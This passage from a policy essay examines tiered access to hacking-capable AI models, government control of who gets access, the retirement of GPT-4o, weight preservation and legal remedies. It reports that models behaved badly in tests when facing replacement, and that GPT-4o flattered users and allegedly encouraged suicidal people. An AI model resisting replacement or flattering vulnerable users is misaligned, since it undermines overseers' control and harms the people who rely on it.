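How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts without verification and 46 under Defense Access, where the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their records are. Because the test measured attacks, many of the blocks under Defense Access were probably intended, and the results are little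 guide to how often the safeguards block honest defenders.

A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, describes its services publicly and supplies a recent work sample or client reference. These criteria are clear, but they exclude new firms, however skilled their testers are. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's rules include no promise of written reasons and no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

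An invented example shows why an appeal would help. Suppose 100 attackers and 9,900 defenders apply for access, and reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders. They turn away 90 attackers and 990 defenders, so about 92% of the people they reject are defenders. If an appeal then admits 80% of the rejected defenders and 10% of the rejected attackers, it lets in 792 defenders and 9 attackers. The appeal is worth having unless one attacker does more than 88 times as much harm as one defender prevents.

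A single attacker seems unlikely to do serious harm with Defense Access, where the model still blocks most attacks, but might well do so with Specialized Access. Appeals should therefore be easiest for Defense Access, the lowest tier, where applicants also have the least influence.

### When a government helps to choose

It can be hard to tell who refused an applicant. In July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The White House has said that the developers decide. If a developer says officials objected and the officials say the developer decided, neither is accountable to the rejected applicant, who also has no official refusal to challenge in court.

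The government's own criteria are less clear than Anthropic's. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) what factors officials were using. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described "trusted partner" status, which gives companies access to models before the public, as one of the most sought-after memberships in American business. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Start-ups therefore have to guess at rules that some large companies have read and can prepare for.

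Foreign governments have even fewer options. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic didn't give it the later Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute hasn't lost all access, since it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But companies gave it access voluntarily, so Britain had nothing to enforce and its ministers could only negotiate.

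This may harm Americans too. A US review lasting a few days would do little harm, but an indefinite one could leave a model on sale for months without the institute's independent tests.

### Is choosing recipients a public power?

A developer that decides who gets the best tool for finding software flaws also decides whose hospitals, banks and power stations are safest from attack. People normally expect a government to make such choices and to explain them to voters and courts. On this argument, a company that makes them should publish its criteria, treat similar applicants alike and let those it rejects object. RUSI accepts that tiers of access can be reasonable, but asks who sets them and "with what recourse for those placed on the wrong side of the line".

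One argument against a right to challenge these decisions is that nobody has a general right to buy a dangerous product. A chemical company may turn away a customer it doesn't trust, and a developer that had to supply everyone couldn't restrict a model at all. If choosing some recipients brought burdensome legal duties, the developer might choose none, and the defenders who now have access would lose it. Anthropic also had to act before other companies built similar models, and a public body might have spent months arguing over the criteria for access.

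American constitutional law mostly supports the reply. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private body must follow constitutional rules only in narrow circumstances, such as when it does a job that traditionally only the government has done. Securing software has never been such a job. If officials draw up the list themselves, the Constitution does apply to them, which is another reason it matters who made the decision.

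Medicine is a closer comparison than chemicals. In the early 1960s, a Seattle kidney centre had far too few dialysis machines for the patients who would die without them. An anonymous committee of seven, mostly people without medical training, chose among the suitable patients, considering their income, family and standing in the community. The centre had no duty to treat everyone, but many people were appalled when they learned how the committee decided. Congress largely ended the rationing in 1972 by paying for dialysis through Medicare. Money alone wouldn't have solved the problem with Mythos Preview because, unlike the shortage of dialysis machines, its scarcity was partly deliberate.

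Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic had no duty to supply Mythos Preview to anyone, but once it supplied some defenders, it arguably owed the others an explanation. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Such a body could hear complaints without forcing a developer to release anything.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

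Developers retire most models for commercial reasons, because running an old model ties up computing power and staff they would rather use for a new one. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, although other companies could still build on it through the API. Some users had arranged their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its warm manner and described the change as losing a friend.

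After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users complained in large numbers, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is short for someone who has to rebuild a year of work, and arguably less notice than Altman had promised. Some business customers could keep using the model inside customised versions of ChatGPT until April.

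OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The share was low partly because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. This time a campaign to save it failed.

OpenAI may still have been right to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Several families have since sued, claiming that the model encouraged relatives who were thinking about suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the best-known case. Users' distress at losing a model doesn't prove that the model was good for them, but it is a good reason to warn them and give them time to adjust.

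The complaints in August worked because OpenAI had millions of subscribers who could cancel. Complaints from researchers have also worked. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. After an outcry, it kept Codex available to researchers. Organizations that were never given access to a model, such as a rural hospital without Mythos Preview, can't apply pressure by threatening to cancel.

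### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses significantly inside the company. Before retiring a model, Anthropic asks the model about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them. Anthropic's reasons for these policies include the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research, and uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own. It also said that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

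Preserving a model's weights allows a mistaken retirement to be reversed, but doesn't give anyone access to the model. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, with API access on request. Doing this for every old model would be expensive, and old models may have weaker safeguards.

Users can't enforce Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' files, and the company can change it, as it changed its pause pledge. If Anthropic failed, whoever bought its assets might delete the files. A copy held securely by a public archive would survive, but it would also give thieves another target.

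### What contracts and the law offer

A contract usually helps less than a customer expects. OpenAI's consumer terms promise advance notice and a refund of unused fees if the company discontinues its services, but ChatGPT kept running when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it. A large business can negotiate for more, such as a guaranteed period of access or payment for the cost of switching. Anthropic's policy is to give API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That policy did not help customers in June, when the government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours.

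European consumer law gives users more protection. Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, a company may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. If the change harms a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must warn her reasonably in advance. She then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, unless she can keep the old version at no extra cost. A subscriber in Paris could therefore argue that OpenAI should have warned her before it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. But she would have to show that the change harmed her in more than a minor way, and even then she could only leave with a refund for the unused time. She couldn't make OpenAI bring GPT-4o back.

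In the United States, a subscriber could sue under a state's consumer protection law if OpenAI had misled her about which models she was paying for. Her case would be weak if the company had only decided later to change which models it offered.

Challenges under competition law would mainly come from businesses. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, and the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that exceptions are rare even for a monopolist. In the best-known exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a dominant ski company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Windsurf's situation looks a little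 similar, but Anthropic had strong competitors and wasn't obviously dominant.

EU law may help a business more. In 2025 the EU's highest court considered Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto. It ruled that a dominant company may break the law by shutting a rival out of a platform it built for others to use, even if the rival could survive without it. The company can defend itself by showing that access would endanger the platform's security. A developer withholding a model that can hack would rely on the same defence, and a court would have to decide whether the danger was real.

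### Remedies that exist and remedies that don't

| Remedy | What exists | What people have proposed or could add |
|---|---|---|
| Published selection criteria | Anthropic's verification programme has had them since October 2026 | Criteria for the government's trusted partners |
| Written reasons | The European Commission must give them to a developer when it orders a model's withdrawal | Reasons for rejected applicants |
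| Appeal | OpenAI reviews account suspensions itself; Anthropic lets applicants reapply | Review by someone outside the company |
| Notice period | Anthropic's 60 days for its API; EU consumer law requires reasonable notice of harmful changes | A fixed legal minimum |
| Researcher access | Voluntary programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic | A right to access for researchers whom an independent body has vetted |
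| Automatic expiry | Neither Anthropic's tiers nor the June export order had it | Restrictions that end unless someone renews them with reasons |

A developer can publish its criteria with little effort and without giving anyone access. In 2024 Kembery and colleagues recommended that companies publish their criteria for widening access, reducing it and refusing to release a model. They also wanted governments to consider helping "victims of access retraction". A published standard could also protect developers. RUSI argues that a company negotiating alone has little power to resist government pressure, and that a shared standard would make resistance easier.

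Written reasons are harder to provide safely, because telling an attacker which payment record exposed him helps him gain access next time. But telling a small firm that Anthropic couldn't verify its certificate harms nobody. A developer could give ordinary applicants a specific reason and show sensitive reasons only to an independent reviewer, who would hear appeals and could report how often the company had been wrong.

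The EU's Digital Services Act already provides for independent vetting of researchers. A national regulator decides who qualifies for data from the largest online platforms, and the platforms must then normally supply it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar for AI, with universities or another trusted body helping to vet researchers and a fair appeal for those whose accounts a company suspends. Longpre and colleagues worried that companies could use their terms of service to shut out critics. Giving researchers access to a retired model might take only a few servers, since repeating a study doesn't require serving millions of users.

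Advance notice suits commercial retirements but not emergencies, because attackers can use a dangerous model during a month-long notice period.

Automatic expiry would address a different problem, which is that a restriction can continue without anyone deciding to continue it. With an expiry date, the developer or the government would have to review the evidence again before renewing the restriction. An event could also trigger expiry. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If one of them published such a model's weights, denying a defender access to Anthropic's version would protect very little.

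A fixed expiry date could also lead to the release of a dangerous model just because the reviewers were late. When a restriction expires, moving verified defenders up a tier would be safer than opening the model to everyone. A developer should never publish a model's weights because a restriction has expired, since it couldn't take them back if the date turned out to be wrong.
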